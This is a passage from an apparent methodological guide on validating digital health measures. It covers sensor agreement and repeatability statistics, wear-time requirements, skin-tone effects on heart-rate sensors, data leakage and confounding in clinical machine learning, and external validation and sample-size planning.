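For a new measure, researchers can first try to develop a comparator, as they did when they used video to measure scratching at night. If that is impossible, they have to use anchors, preferably several. Because an anchor has different units from the new measure, researchers can only test whether the two rise and fall together. They usually calculate a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship.

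In *Methods for Analytical Validation of Novel Digital Clinical Measures*, Turner, Floden and colleagues (2025) tried this on four existing datasets. The number of screen taps in a daily Parkinson's exercise correlated at −0.33 with selected questions from a standard Parkinson's rating scale. The number of times people woke at night had almost no correlation with questionnaires about self-esteem, anxiety and depression. The two Parkinson's measures covered the same disease over the same period, but the sleep data and questionnaires differed in both topic and period. A weak correlation may therefore reflect a poorly chosen comparison measure rather than a poor sensor.

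Random error also pulls a correlation towards zero. In *Methods for analytical validation of novel digital clinical measures*, Turner, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated step counts and questionnaire answers with a known underlying relationship. The ordinary correlation was too low by 0.16 on average, and by 0.24 when the sensor's error was largest. They also tried confirmatory factor analysis, which uses the separate days and questionnaire items to estimate how much of the variation is error. Its estimates were off by only 0.01 on average but varied more from sample to sample, especially with 35 participants. They suggest using both methods.

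### Agreement with the reference

When the sensor and the reference have the same units, researchers can ask how far apart their values are. Suppose five patients wear the walking sensor for two weeks, with a reference system running alongside it in the first. These invented figures are their average bout lengths in seconds:

| Patient | Reference, week 1 | Sensor, week 1 | Sensor, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
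| A | 20 | 25 | 21 |
| B | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| C | 40 | 43 | 45 |
| D | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| E | 60 | 63 | 66 |

The bias is the average difference between the sensor and the reference. In week 1 the differences are 5, 6, 3, 8 and 3 seconds, so the bias is 5 seconds. Their standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely they spread around that average, is 2.12 seconds. The limits of agreement combine the two:

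limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × SD of the differences = 5 ± 4.2 = 0.8 to 9.2 seconds

About 95% of differences should fall between these limits. As *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* explains, this assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution and that their average and spread are the same for low and high values. Five patients are far too few to check these assumptions or to estimate the limits well. A developer can correct a constant bias by subtracting 5 seconds from every reading, but this does not remove the random spread.

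The correlation between the sensor and the reference in week 1 is 0.99, although the sensor reads too high for every patient. The correlation would still be 0.99 if the software doubled all the sensor's readings, which would make them 50 seconds too high on average. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, which need not be the line where the two values are equal. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) gives an example with a correlation of 0.94 despite overestimates at low values and underestimates at high ones.

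### Repeatability

The two weeks of sensor readings show how much the measure varies when the patient's condition has not changed. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

Here the variance between people is 257 and the variance within people is 6.75, so the ICC is 0.97. Some versions of the ICC also count a constant shift between two sets of readings as error.

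The ICC depends heavily on who takes part. If the five patients had been much more alike, with a variance between them of only 20, the same sensor with the same errors would have had an ICC of 0.75. Two other statistics avoid this problem by expressing the error in seconds:

standard error of measurement = √(variance within people) = 2.6 seconds

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement = 7.2 seconds

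The √2 is there because a change is the difference between two readings, each with its own error. A 5-second rise in one patient's average bout length could easily be chance, despite the excellent ICC. A trial can detect smaller effects because random errors partly cancel out across patients. For the average change in a group of 100, the figure falls to about 0.7 seconds.

### Walking bouts after a hip fracture

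*Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of Real-World Digital Mobility Outcomes* (Berge, Paraschiv-Ionescu and colleagues, 2025) compared a lower-back sensor with a reference system of motion sensors, distance sensors and pressure-sensing insoles. Nineteen older people who had broken a hip wore both for 2.5 hours of ordinary life. The reference system failed or gave poor data for eight of them, so the results come from 11 people and 164 bouts.

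The researchers ended a bout when the person stopped for more than three seconds. If a patient walks for 40 seconds, pauses for four and walks for another 40, this rule gives two bouts of 40 seconds, but a rule that allowed five-second pauses would give one bout of 84 seconds. Two products can count every step correctly and still report very different bout lengths. In the FDA's example, analytical validation checks the step count, but errors can also arise when the software groups steps into bouts, so developers should check the bouts as well.

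The researchers compared six measures. For five, including walking speed and distance, the ICC between the sensor and the reference ranged from 0.50 to 0.99, depending on the measure and bout length. For the sixth, stride length, it was only 0.30 to 0.49. Most measures were more accurate and reliable in bouts longer than 30 seconds than in bouts of 10 to 30 seconds. Leaving out short bouts would improve the figures, but most of these patients' bouts were short. The sensor overestimated speed and distance in the frailer patients, by an average of 13.5% to 32.6% depending on the measure and bout length, and slightly underestimated them in the fitter ones. If this pattern holds in larger groups, the sensor would understate a patient's recovery, because its error would shrink and then reverse as the patient improved.

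These figures cover only bouts that both systems detected and that overlapped for more than 80% of their duration. They leave out bouts that the sensor missed, falsely detected or split in two, and these errors matter most for bout length.

### Missing data and minimum wear time

Patients take sensors off, forget to charge them and drop out of studies. Buekers, Chernova and colleagues (2025), in *Digital assessment of real-world walking in people with impaired mobility*, worked out how much data is enough. They asked people with lung disease, multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease or a hip fracture to wear a lower-back sensor for a week, and analysed 24 walking measures using a total of 13,191 days of data from 2,153 people.

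They first compared days of short wear with days when people wore the sensor for at least 14 of the 15 hours between 7:00 and 22:00. Step counts needed more than 13 or 14 hours, depending on the disease, because any steps taken without the sensor are missing from the total. Average bout length is less sensitive to missing hours, since the recorded bouts may still be typical of the day. It needed more than 11 hours in Parkinson's disease and had no minimum in lung disease.

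They then calculated how many days would bring the ICC to 0.80. Averaging over k days divides the variance within people by k:

ICC for k days = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people / k)

For example, if the two variances are equal, one day gives an ICC of 0.50 and four days give 0.80. In the actual data, average bout length needed three days for people with lung disease or a hip fracture, and four for people with multiple sclerosis or Parkinson's disease.

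For studies with several measures or diseases, Buekers and colleagues recommend that participants wear the sensor for more than 12 hours a day on at least three days. This is a compromise, because raising the limit to 14 hours would have excluded up to 15% more participants, and people who wore the sensor less tended to be in worse health. A strict rule can therefore make the remaining measurements more reliable but the group less representative. The four diseases did not include heart disease, so the developer in the FDA's example would need to repeat the analysis. Three days might well be too few to measure bout length reliably.

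### Placement, vehicles and skin

The FDA lists wearing a sensor in the wrong place, such as on the wrist instead of the hip, as a possible source of error. A patient who pushes a walking frame keeps the wrists fairly still, so an algorithm designed for the hip may miss many of the steps if the sensor is on the wrist.

The agency also warns that software may mistake a vehicle ride for a walking bout, an error that can affect bout length far more than the number of bouts. If a patient takes 20 walks of 30 seconds each and the software also records a ten-minute bus ride as walking, the number of bouts rises only from 20 to 21, but their average length almost doubles, from 30 to 57 seconds. The median stays at 30 seconds, so a developer can reduce the effect of the error by reporting the median instead. A validation study should also include some journeys by car or bus, since testing the algorithm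 only on people walking cannot reveal this error.

Optical heart-rate sensors depend on light passing through the skin. Melanin, the skin's natural pigment, can reduce the amount that gets through, so larger errors in darker skin are plausible. In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) report that earlier studies of heart rate had mixed results and that none had measured melanin. They estimated it in 28 adults with a colorimeter, an instrument that measures skin colour.

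Tattoo pigment can interfere badly with optical heart rate readings. In *The Effect of Tattoos on Heart Rate Validity* (Navalta, Perez and colleagues, 2025), 25 people wore an optical armband on tattooed skin and a chest strap as the reference. The average error was 22.9% at rest, 7.5% when walking and 5.1% when running. At a resting heart rate of 70 beats a minute, an error of 22.9% is 16 beats a minute. Tattoo ink is a different pigment from melanin and lies deeper in the skin, so these figures are not estimates of the error in dark skin.

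Developers have to test a sensor across the full range of skin tones, both at rest and during exercise, because movement also disturbs the signal. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) used this design, with light, medium and darker groups and three levels of exercise. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) had 58 participants, but none had type VI skin, the darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, so the study cannot establish accuracy for that group. Icenhower, Murphy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* that researchers must repeat such studies regularly because manufacturers keep changing their devices.

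### Models without an intermediate measurement

The walking example suits V3+ because each stage produces something that researchers can check. If the bout lengths are wrong, they can check the steps, and if the steps are wrong, they can check the acceleration. Models trained end to end, such as the ECG programs for low ejection fraction, go straight from the signal to a diagnosis. Developers of the ECG programs can still verify the electrodes and test whether nurses attach them properly. But analytical validation has no obvious place, because the model's internal values do not correspond to any named quantity that a reference could measure. Developers can only compare the model's output with the patient's actual diagnosis, which is clinical validation.

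Goldsack and colleagues say that a measure too new to have a reference needs stronger evidence of clinical validity and usefulness. The same reasoning applies to end-to-end models. When analytical validation falls short, Turner, Floden and colleagues also recommend testing repeatability, reliability and the ability to detect change. Developers can adapt some of these tests to a score.

To test repeatability, researchers can record the same person twice within a few minutes, before the disease could have changed, and calculate the standard error of measurement for the score. If that error is 0.05 and the threshold for a positive result is 0.30, a patient whose score averages 0.33 would get a negative result about 27% of the time by chance.

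Developers can also add known amounts of interference, such as mains hum or the electrical noise of tense muscles, to clean recordings and observe how much it takes to change the result. Ideally, the software's quality check rejects a recording before the noise is strong enough to change the result.

To test agreement across devices, researchers record the same person on two devices, at the same time if possible. *Digital mobility assessment using wearable devices in people with Parkinson's disease* (2026) cites earlier work that found excellent agreement between two models of motion sensor when both used the same walking algorithms. An end-to-end model needs its own test because it may have fitted a quirk of one manufacturer's equipment. It could then give highly repeatable scores on that equipment and quite different ones on another manufacturer's.

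All three tests measure only how stable the score is. A program that gave every patient a score of 0.5 would pass them, so the developer still has to show that the score is related to the disease.

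## Testing the link to disease

Clinical validation requires different evidence for different claims, because a measure that separates sick people from healthy ones may be useless for following one patient over time.

### Four kinds of claim

A measure meant to reflect the severity of a disease should differ between groups of patients whose severity doctors already know. In *Testing the construct validity of real-world digital mobility outcomes in multiple sclerosis*, Brittain, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 walking measures from a sensor that 556 people with the disease wore on the lower back for a week. The researchers used a standard disability scale to divide the participants into those who could walk more than 500 metres unaided, those who could walk 100 to 499 metres, and those who needed a walking aid. Twenty-three of the measures showed a consistent trend across the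 three groups.

Distinguishing patients by their level of disability is a harder test than distinguishing patients from healthy people. But these levels of the disability scale reflect how far people can walk, so the result links the sensor more to walking ability than to damage in the nervous system. The average age also rose from 49 in the least disabled group to 55 in the most disabled, which may explain part of the trend.

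Brittain and colleagues also predicted in advance how strongly each measure would correlate with four existing measures of disability and walking, and the results supported 19 of the 24 predictions. As a further check, they compared the walking measures with systolic blood pressure, expecting almost no correlation, and found almost none.

A measure for monitoring patients has to stay steady while the disease is steady. Recordings a few days apart can't show this, because slower changes unrelated to the disease, such as people walking less in winter, may affect the measure. Researchers can follow patients for as long as a trial would last and see whether the values drift in those who report no change in their condition. The FDA lists such drift as a possible source of error.

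The measure also has to change when the disease changes, which is harder to test. *Effects of a home-based exercise and physical activity intervention after inpatient rehabilitation* reports on a randomised trial in older adults with cognitive impairment. After the programme, the exercise group walked 0.02 metres per second faster than the control group in bouts of 10 to 30 seconds, but took no more steps per day. The difference in speed had disappeared 12 weeks later. Either the programme had no effect on how much people walked, or the step count failed to detect the effect. Researchers need an independent sign of change, such as the patients' own reports, to determine which explanation is correct.

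To support a forecast, researchers must take the measurement first and then wait for the outcome. They should also compare the forecast with one based on what doctors already know. *Vocal Prognostic Digital Biomarkers in Monitoring Chronic Heart Failure* (2026) used 2 to 14 days of measurements to detect worsening health, with standard care as the baseline. Voice features from sustained vowels helped predict how patients' health would develop, but so did age. Age barely changes in two weeks, so it can help doctors tell which patients are at higher risk but not when one of them starts to get worse.

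Showing that a digital measure correlates with current signs of disease is weaker evidence than showing that it predicts later disease. *Validation status of cognitive digital assessments by the FDA BEST framework* (2025) found that digital memory and thinking tests correlate with amyloid and tau, two proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease. The paper calls for longer studies before anyone relies on the tests as risk or monitoring biomarkers.

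### A sound study

Suppose a company claims that its phone app can detect Parkinson's disease from the voices of patients referred by family doctors for a new tremor. A good study would invite every such patient in the order they arrive at the clinic. If the researchers chose the patients themselves, they could leave out the doubtful cases, where doctors most need help.

A neurologist then diagnoses each patient without seeing the app's result. Otherwise, a high score might lead the neurologist to diagnose Parkinson's in an uncertain case, making the app look more accurate than it is. Early Parkinson's is hard to diagnose, so the neurologist may need to see the patients again a year or two later.

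The company has to set the threshold before the study. If it tries 50 thresholds on the results and reports the best one, part of that threshold's success will be luck. The analysis plan should also state in advance the main outcome to be measured, the number of patients and how to handle unusable recordings. Leaving out every patient whose voice was too weak to record, for example, could remove the most severe cases.

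*Recruitment of the multiple sclerosis cohort* reports that researchers invited 1,416 people and enrolled 602 in the cohort that Brittain and colleagues studied. Among the 616 who declined screening, 44% gave lack of interest as the main reason, 25% the time required and 13% the travel. If people who find travel difficult also walk less, the sample underrepresents them.

Most research on these biomarkers falls well short of this design. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Biomarkers for Early Detection and Monitoring*, most published studies use old data from convenience cohorts, meaning people whose data were easy to get.

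### Severe cases and healthy volunteers

The easiest way to collect data is to record patients with an obvious disease and compare them with healthy volunteers. *Do you have COVID-19?* (Vahedian-azimi, Keramatfar and colleagues, 2021) compared the voices of 203 COVID-19 patients with those of 171 healthy people. But a screening tool also has to tell COVID-19 from colds, flu and asthma, and a comparison with healthy people can't show whether it does.

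The tremor app's accuracy can depend heavily on who is tested. Suppose it flags 48 of 50 people with advanced Parkinson's and 2 of 50 healthy volunteers, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 96%. In the clinic, the patients with Parkinson's have an early form that barely affects the voice, and the others have tremors from different causes, some of which also make the voice shake. There, the unchanged app might flag 30 of 50 patients with Parkinson's and 15 of 50 without it, which would lower its sensitivity to 60% and its specificity to 70%.

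### The same person in training and test data

A phone or wearable can record one person hundreds of times. If researchers split the recordings at random, most people will have some in both the training and test data. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is a problem, using four imaginary people. The two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres a second respectively, and the two with Parkinson's always walk at 0.6 and 0.2.

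If a model learns from three of the four people and then classifies the fourth by walking speed, its accuracy will be about 50%, because one healthy person walks more slowly than one of the patients. Suppose instead that each person has ten recordings and the researchers split these at random between training and testing. The training data then include recordings of the healthy person who walks at 0.4 metres a second, so the model classifies that person's other recordings correctly. It reaches 100% accuracy by recognising the four people, which does not help it classify anyone new.

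Saeb and colleagues then used real phone data from 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs, to compare the two ways of splitting. With data from only two people, the error was 2% when they split by recording and 27% when they split by person. With all 30 people, the error was still about 2% when they split by recording but fell to about 7% when they split by person.

In a review of 62 studies that used phones or wearables for clinical prediction, 28 had split their training and test data by recording rather than by person. The median error in those 28 studies was 5.6%, compared with 13% in the studies that split by person. The studies covered different diseases and methods, so the split may not explain the whole gap.

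Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, developed a test for whether a model recognises individuals. They shuffled the diagnoses among the participants, so that all of one person's recordings carried the same, possibly wrong, diagnosis. They trained a model on half of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The shuffled diagnoses contain no information about disease, so a model that can't recognise individuals should have an AUC of about 0.5.

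They applied this test to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's recorded themselves on their phones. For voice recordings from 22 men, the AUC with shuffled diagnoses was typically about 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses was no better, so the model had probably learned to recognise the individual men and little or nothing about Parkinson's. For data from a finger-tapping exercise, the AUC with shuffled diagnoses was again far above 0.5, but the AUC with the true diagnoses was higher still, which is evidence that the model had also detected the disease.

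Recognising individuals becomes harder as their number grows, so the false accuracy shrinks in larger studies, but many datasets are still small. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) reanalysed 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's. Using the same type of model, they changed only whether the split between training and test data kept each person's recordings together. Keeping them together lowered the AUC from 0.892 to 0.693. The size of the drop is uncertain because only eight of the people were healthy, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.33.

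They also tried to predict the severity of Parkinson's from 5,875 home voice recordings of 42 patients. For patients who were not in the training data, the model's predictions were off by 9.12 points on average. Predicting the average training score for every patient gave a smaller error of 8.91 points, so using the voice recordings did not improve the predictions.

Information can also leak when researchers choose which features to use. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had 22,277 measurements of gene activity to choose from in blood samples from 59 people, and picked the 50 that best separated patients from healthy people. The AUC was 0.998 when they picked the 50 using the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, and 0.711 when they used the training data alone. Among thousands of measurements, some will match the diagnoses in a small test set by chance, and picking from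 the whole dataset favors those. The same can happen with thousands of voice or movement features.

There can be a real signal even when there is a leak. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* studied depression with electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. A model trained only to recognise individuals could reproduce the diagnoses perfectly. Yet when the researchers split the data by person, the AUC for depression fell only from 0.9996 to 0.939. Splitting by person is simple, but *The AHEPA EEG benchmark*, a review of dementia research, lists papers from as late as 2025 that did not clearly do so.

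### Confounding by age, site and device

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a reply to Saeb and colleagues, Little argues that splitting the data by person leaves an important problem unsolved. If the patients are older than the healthy people, a model can separate the groups by age even when nobody in the test data was in the training data. Age is then a confounder, a factor related to both the diagnosis and the recording.

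Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, found this problem in a Swedish dataset on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that blocks airflow. Participants had recorded themselves holding a vowel. The original researchers reported that the patients and the healthy group both averaged about 72 years old. When Kafentzis and Arvaniti counted each person once, the patients were nearly eight years older on average. The original figures probably counted every recording separately, and one healthy 80-year-old had supplied 306 of the 1,246 recordings.

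They left that person out and trained models on different information about the other 67. They then tested the models again on about 24 pairs, each with one patient and one healthy person no more than two years apart in age. The figures are AUCs:

| Information given to the model | All 67 people | Age-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.709 | 0.531 |
| Age, gender and voice | 0.712 | 0.626 |
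| Voice only | 0.696 | 0.717 |

In the full group, age alone predicted COPD about as well as voice did, so a good result there was not evidence that voice reveals COPD. In the matched pairs, age was almost useless, but voice remained predictive (0.717, confidence interval 0.552 to 0.859). This suggests that voice carries a signal of COPD unrelated to age, although the interval is wide and differences in recording conditions could still explain the result.

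Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, tested for the effect of recording conditions by training models on only the silent parts of five clinical speech datasets. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in a number between 0 and 1. In a dataset on dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, one model scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on the full recordings. It also identified from silence where researchers had recorded people who stutter, with a score of 0.89.

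The problem was worse in some datasets than in others. In one of the two Parkinson's datasets, the same model's score fell from 0.74 on the full recordings to 0.46 on silence. The dysarthria dataset has only 15 speakers, so about three were left for testing. Silent parts may also contain breathing, which a disease can affect. Still, if a model works just as well on silence, its developer has no good evidence that it detects a change in speech.

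Fixing one confounder can introduce another. *Comparator Loss* (2025) had to add new recordings of healthy volunteers to get groups of similar age and sex. These were more often made under controlled conditions than the other recordings, so a model could separate the groups partly by recording quality.

Medical images have the same problem. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a skin cancer model that was more likely to classify a mole as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. Another model linked pneumonia with portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds.

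### Labels from billing codes

Hospitals enter billing codes to claim payment, and researchers often use them as cheap labels for large datasets. But a doctor may enter the code for heart failure to justify a scan that then rules it out, and a patient whose heart failure nobody has noticed has no code at all. (Viz HCM's test data had a similar weakness, since a chart that didn't mention the disease could count as a negative.)

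These errors usually make a model look worse than it is if they are random, but can make it look better if they follow a pattern. Suppose a heart clinic enters the heart failure code for nearly everyone it sees and uses one make of ECG machine, while family doctors use another make and rarely enter the code. A model that distinguishes the two makes will agree well with the codes, including the wrong ones. Testing the model on patients held back from training won't reveal the problem, because their codes have the same errors.

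Researchers can check a random sample of the codes against echocardiograms or full medical records. *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable monitoring, recommends that every study report who or what produced its labels, whether anyone corrected them, and how their timing relates to the recordings.

### A reference standard that includes the model's input

A model will agree with a reference standard more than it should if both use the same information. *Change in walking cadence as a digital outcome measure* gives an example. Walking speed depends partly on cadence, the number of steps a person takes per minute. In 213 older adults who had completed a walking programme, the researchers used the change in cadence to identify those whose walking speed had improved by more than 0.1 metres a second, with an AUC of 0.90.

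But the researchers measured cadence during the walking tests, including the one that determined speed. Speed is cadence multiplied by step length, so anyone who takes more steps per minute without shortening them must walk faster, and some of the agreement follows from arithmetic. The result supports using cadence instead of timing people over a known distance. To show that cadence from a wearable at home reflects improvement, researchers would have to record it there and compare it with a separate test.

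ECG models can have the same fault. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly from the ECG, so the output of a model that uses the same tracing will tend to match their diagnosis even when it is wrong. A better reference would be the diagnosis of a panel of cardiologists who see blood tests and images of the arteries but not the ECG.

### Detecting COVID-19 from recorded sounds

During the pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing and speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found that 93 papers had reported promising results by July 2022, 44 of them with an AUC or F1 score above 0.90. Their own study, part of the UK government's pandemic response, recruited people between March 2021 and March 2022 and had an analysis plan fixed in advance.

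One study collected recordings from 67,842 people with PCR results for COVID-19, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. Participants read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply and coughed. Some came from the national Test and Trace service, where most people had taken a test because they felt ill. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and a higher proportion of them were negative.

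This way of recruiting made symptoms much more predictive of infection than they normally are. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the participants, whereas the researchers estimated it at 0.15 for a random sample of a population with 2% infected. A model could therefore do well by detecting that someone sounded ill, whatever the cause.

When the researchers randomly assigned each person to the training or test set, the best model had an AUC of 0.846. They then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched so that there were equal numbers of each for every combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and six answers about symptoms and asthma. The AUC fell to 0.619. Training on matched data as well raised the AUC only to 0.635. Further checks were inconclusive, but suggested that background sounds or unreported symptoms might account for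 some of the remaining accuracy.

COVID-19 causes coughs, so matching on coughs removes part of the disease's real effect on the voice. The matched result of 0.619 therefore understates how much a recording can reveal about infection. But people already know whether they have a cough. In practice, it matters more whether a recording adds anything to what they could report themselves, and the matched result measures this.

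### Whether a confounded signal can still be useful

A doctor who wants to find infected people may not care why a model works. Coppock and colleagues tested this argument too. They assembled a test group to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The audio model had an AUC of 0.733, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A model that used symptoms and basic facts such as age, without any recording, reached 0.757, and combining the two gave 0.787. That gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but whether it would make a better screening test depended on how common the infection was and how much harm it did to isolate people unnecessarily.

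A confounded signal can be useful only if the confounder is related to the disease in the same way wherever doctors use the model, and the model does better than measuring the confounder directly. Age often meets the first condition because many diseases become more common with age, but it rarely meets the second because doctors can ask patients their age. A difference in microphones usually fails the first condition, because a clinic will record everyone on the same equipment.

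A model that relies on a confounder may also learn less about the disease. In the COPD study, models that had age available during training had an average AUC of 0.603 on the age-matched pairs, compared with 0.685 for models that did not. A clinic whose patients are all about 70 would be better off with a model that did not have age available during training.

Removing the confounding doesn't guarantee a useful test. Kafentzis and Arvaniti also let their models output "either" for uncertain cases, and set them to include the correct answer for at least 90% of people. The models that did not use age gave a definite answer for only 25% to 39% of participants.

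Even if a score were useful in screening, that would support only the claim that it predicts disease. In a drug trial, a score that depends partly on the microphone could improve only because a participant bought a new phone.

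## Validation in new patients, hospitals and devices

A model can be free of data leakage and confounding in its own dataset and still perform badly in another hospital. Internal validation estimates how well the model will perform on new patients from the same source as the training data. External validation tests the unchanged model on data from people, places or equipment that its developers did not use.

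### Internal validation

The simplest method is a split sample, in which developers hold some patients back for testing, as Anumana did with 30% of its patients. Anumana had 93,722 patients, enough to do this with little loss. A study with 200 patients would have only 60 for the test, perhaps 12 of them with the disease, so a different random split could give a very different AUC. *Tutorial*, a 2024 guide to prediction research on blood clots, advises against random splits and recommends two methods that use all the data.

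In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into, say, ten groups, train a model on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until they have used each group for testing once.

In bootstrapping, they draw patients at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and about 37% not at all. The researchers build a model on this sample and measure its AUC both there and in the original dataset. The difference, called optimism, is an estimate of how much overfitting inflates the result. They repeat the process several hundred times and correct the AUC of the actual model:

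corrected AUC = AUC on the training data − average optimism

If the AUC on the training data is 0.90 and the average optimism is 0.06, the corrected AUC is 0.84. Both methods work only if the researchers repeat every step, including the choice of features, each time.

When the data come from several hospitals, researchers can leave out one hospital at a time, build the model on the others, and test it on the one left out. This is called internal-external validation, and it gives an early idea of how performance varies between hospitals. But each round tests a slightly different model, so researchers still need to test the final model, built on data from all the hospitals, separately.

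### External validation

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) define external validation in *PROBAST+AI* as testing a model on participants whose data were not used to develop it. This definition covers next year's patients at the same hospital as well as patients on another continent, so readers need to know what was new in the test.

| What is new | Example | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
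| Time | The same hospital's patients two years later | Effects of changes in treatment, coding or software |
| Place | Hospitals in another health system | Dependence on one hospital's patients or habits |
| Population | Family doctors' patients, after training at a heart clinic | Errors in people with milder or different disease |
| Equipment | ECG machines from another manufacturer | Dependence on a quirk of one device |

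*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a 2022 review of published advice, rates testing a model at a later time as weak evidence. The staff, machines and referral habits may hardly have changed by then.

A study at a new hospital often changes both the patients and the machines. If performance falls, the researchers can't tell which change is responsible. Recording the same patients on two machines separates the two causes.

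The software has to stay unchanged during validation, whether the patients, the hospital or the device is new. This includes its threshold, its signal cleaning and its rule for rejecting poor recordings. If researchers find that a program misses too many cases at a new hospital, then lower the threshold and report the improved sensitivity, they have tuned the program on the test data. The new threshold needs to be tested on other patients.

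### Why performance changes

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to expect a model's results to differ between places: patients vary, measurement procedures vary, and both change over time.

A model's performance can vary widely between groups of patients. This happened with a dementia model based on blood proteins, which is not a digital biomarker but faces the same problem. Its developers trained it on data from 253 people with mild cognitive impairment to predict who would develop dementia, then tested it in two other groups. *Individualized prediction of clinical progression to dementia using plasma biomarkers* reports a C statistic, the equivalent of an AUC for events over time, of 0.77 in one group and 0.56 in the other. A researcher who tested the model in only one of these groups would have judged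 it either good or almost useless.

The result was also hard to foresee. In the group where the model failed, 42% of people developed dementia, close to the 39% in the original group, and average memory test scores were the same in both. In the group where it worked, only 17% developed dementia. Age may partly explain the failure, since the group where the model failed was about ten years older than the original group, but the group where it worked was also seven years older.

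Case mix, the range of patients and conditions in the test group, affects the performance of even a model that measures everything correctly. It is easier to rank people aged 40 to 90 by their risk of heart disease than people aged 70 to 75, because age explains much of the difference in risk in the wider group. A difference in prevalence changes the predictive values. It often changes the sensitivity and specificity too, because a hospital with more cases usually has a different mix of mild and severe ones.

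Hardware can change the signal before the model receives it. Two ECG machines may filter the same heartbeat differently and record slightly different waveforms. Hospital workflow determines who takes the test and when. If one hospital records an ECG for every admission and another only for patients with chest pain, the tested patients without the target disease will be sicker at the second hospital and harder to distinguish from those with it.

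A model can appear less accurate at a hospital with better diagnosis because hospitals label patients differently. A hospital that scans many people finds mild cases that another hospital would miss. If the model misses those cases too, its measured sensitivity will be lower at the hospital that scans more people.

### How many patients a study needs

For sensitivity, only the number of people with the condition matters. An approximate 95% confidence interval is:

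sensitivity ± 1.96 × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of people with the condition]

A developer who expects a sensitivity of 85% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points needs 196 people with the condition. At a prevalence of 1%, finding them requires testing about 19,600 people, so developers often add known cases to the sample.

In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommended testing models that predict risks on data with at least 100 events (people who have the predicted outcome), and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this rule of thumb only a starting point because the number needed also depends on the model and the patients.

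A small validation study can make an accurate model look badly wrong by chance. One simulation showed this with a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. It generated 100 studies of 100 patients each, in which the model's predictions were correct by design. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk still ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies.

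To plan a real study of this model, Riley and colleagues chose how wide the confidence interval for each measure could be and calculated the sample size each one required. Estimating the AUC required 347 patients. Estimating the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The study should use the largest of these sample sizes, and recruit 999 patients if 5% are likely to have missing data. The rule of 100 events would have given only 233 patients. Narrowing the confidence interval for the slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would more than double the required sample, to 2,137 patients.

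These calculations treat the model as fixed. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that the same training method would have produced a somewhat different model from a different sample of patients. They divide the uncertainty in a performance figure into two parts:

total variance = variance due to the model + variance due to the validation sample

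They estimate the model's share of the variance by generating many versions of the model that are compatible with the training data and measuring how much performance varies among them. In their case study, this share was 12% for the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) but 78% for the calibration slope. Recruiting more validation patients would do little to reduce uncertainty about the slope, because most of it comes from the limited training data.

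A hospital that buys a locked program will use only one version, so the usual confidence interval describes that version's performance. The extra uncertainty matters more if the maker plans to retrain the model. Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that buyers should consider both, because a model built on weak evidence may not keep its performance after an update.

### The Viz HCM test

Viz.ai tested Viz HCM, its ECG program for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, on 3,196 cases from three Massachusetts hospitals. The program flagged 199 of the 291 people with the disease (68.4% sensitivity) and 25 of the 2,905 people without it (99.1% specificity).

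The positive predictive value was 89% in this sample but only 13.7% (confidence interval 10.1% to 19.9%) at the disease's real prevalence of 0.2%. Viz.ai would have needed about 145,000 people to find 291 cases without adding known cases to the sample.

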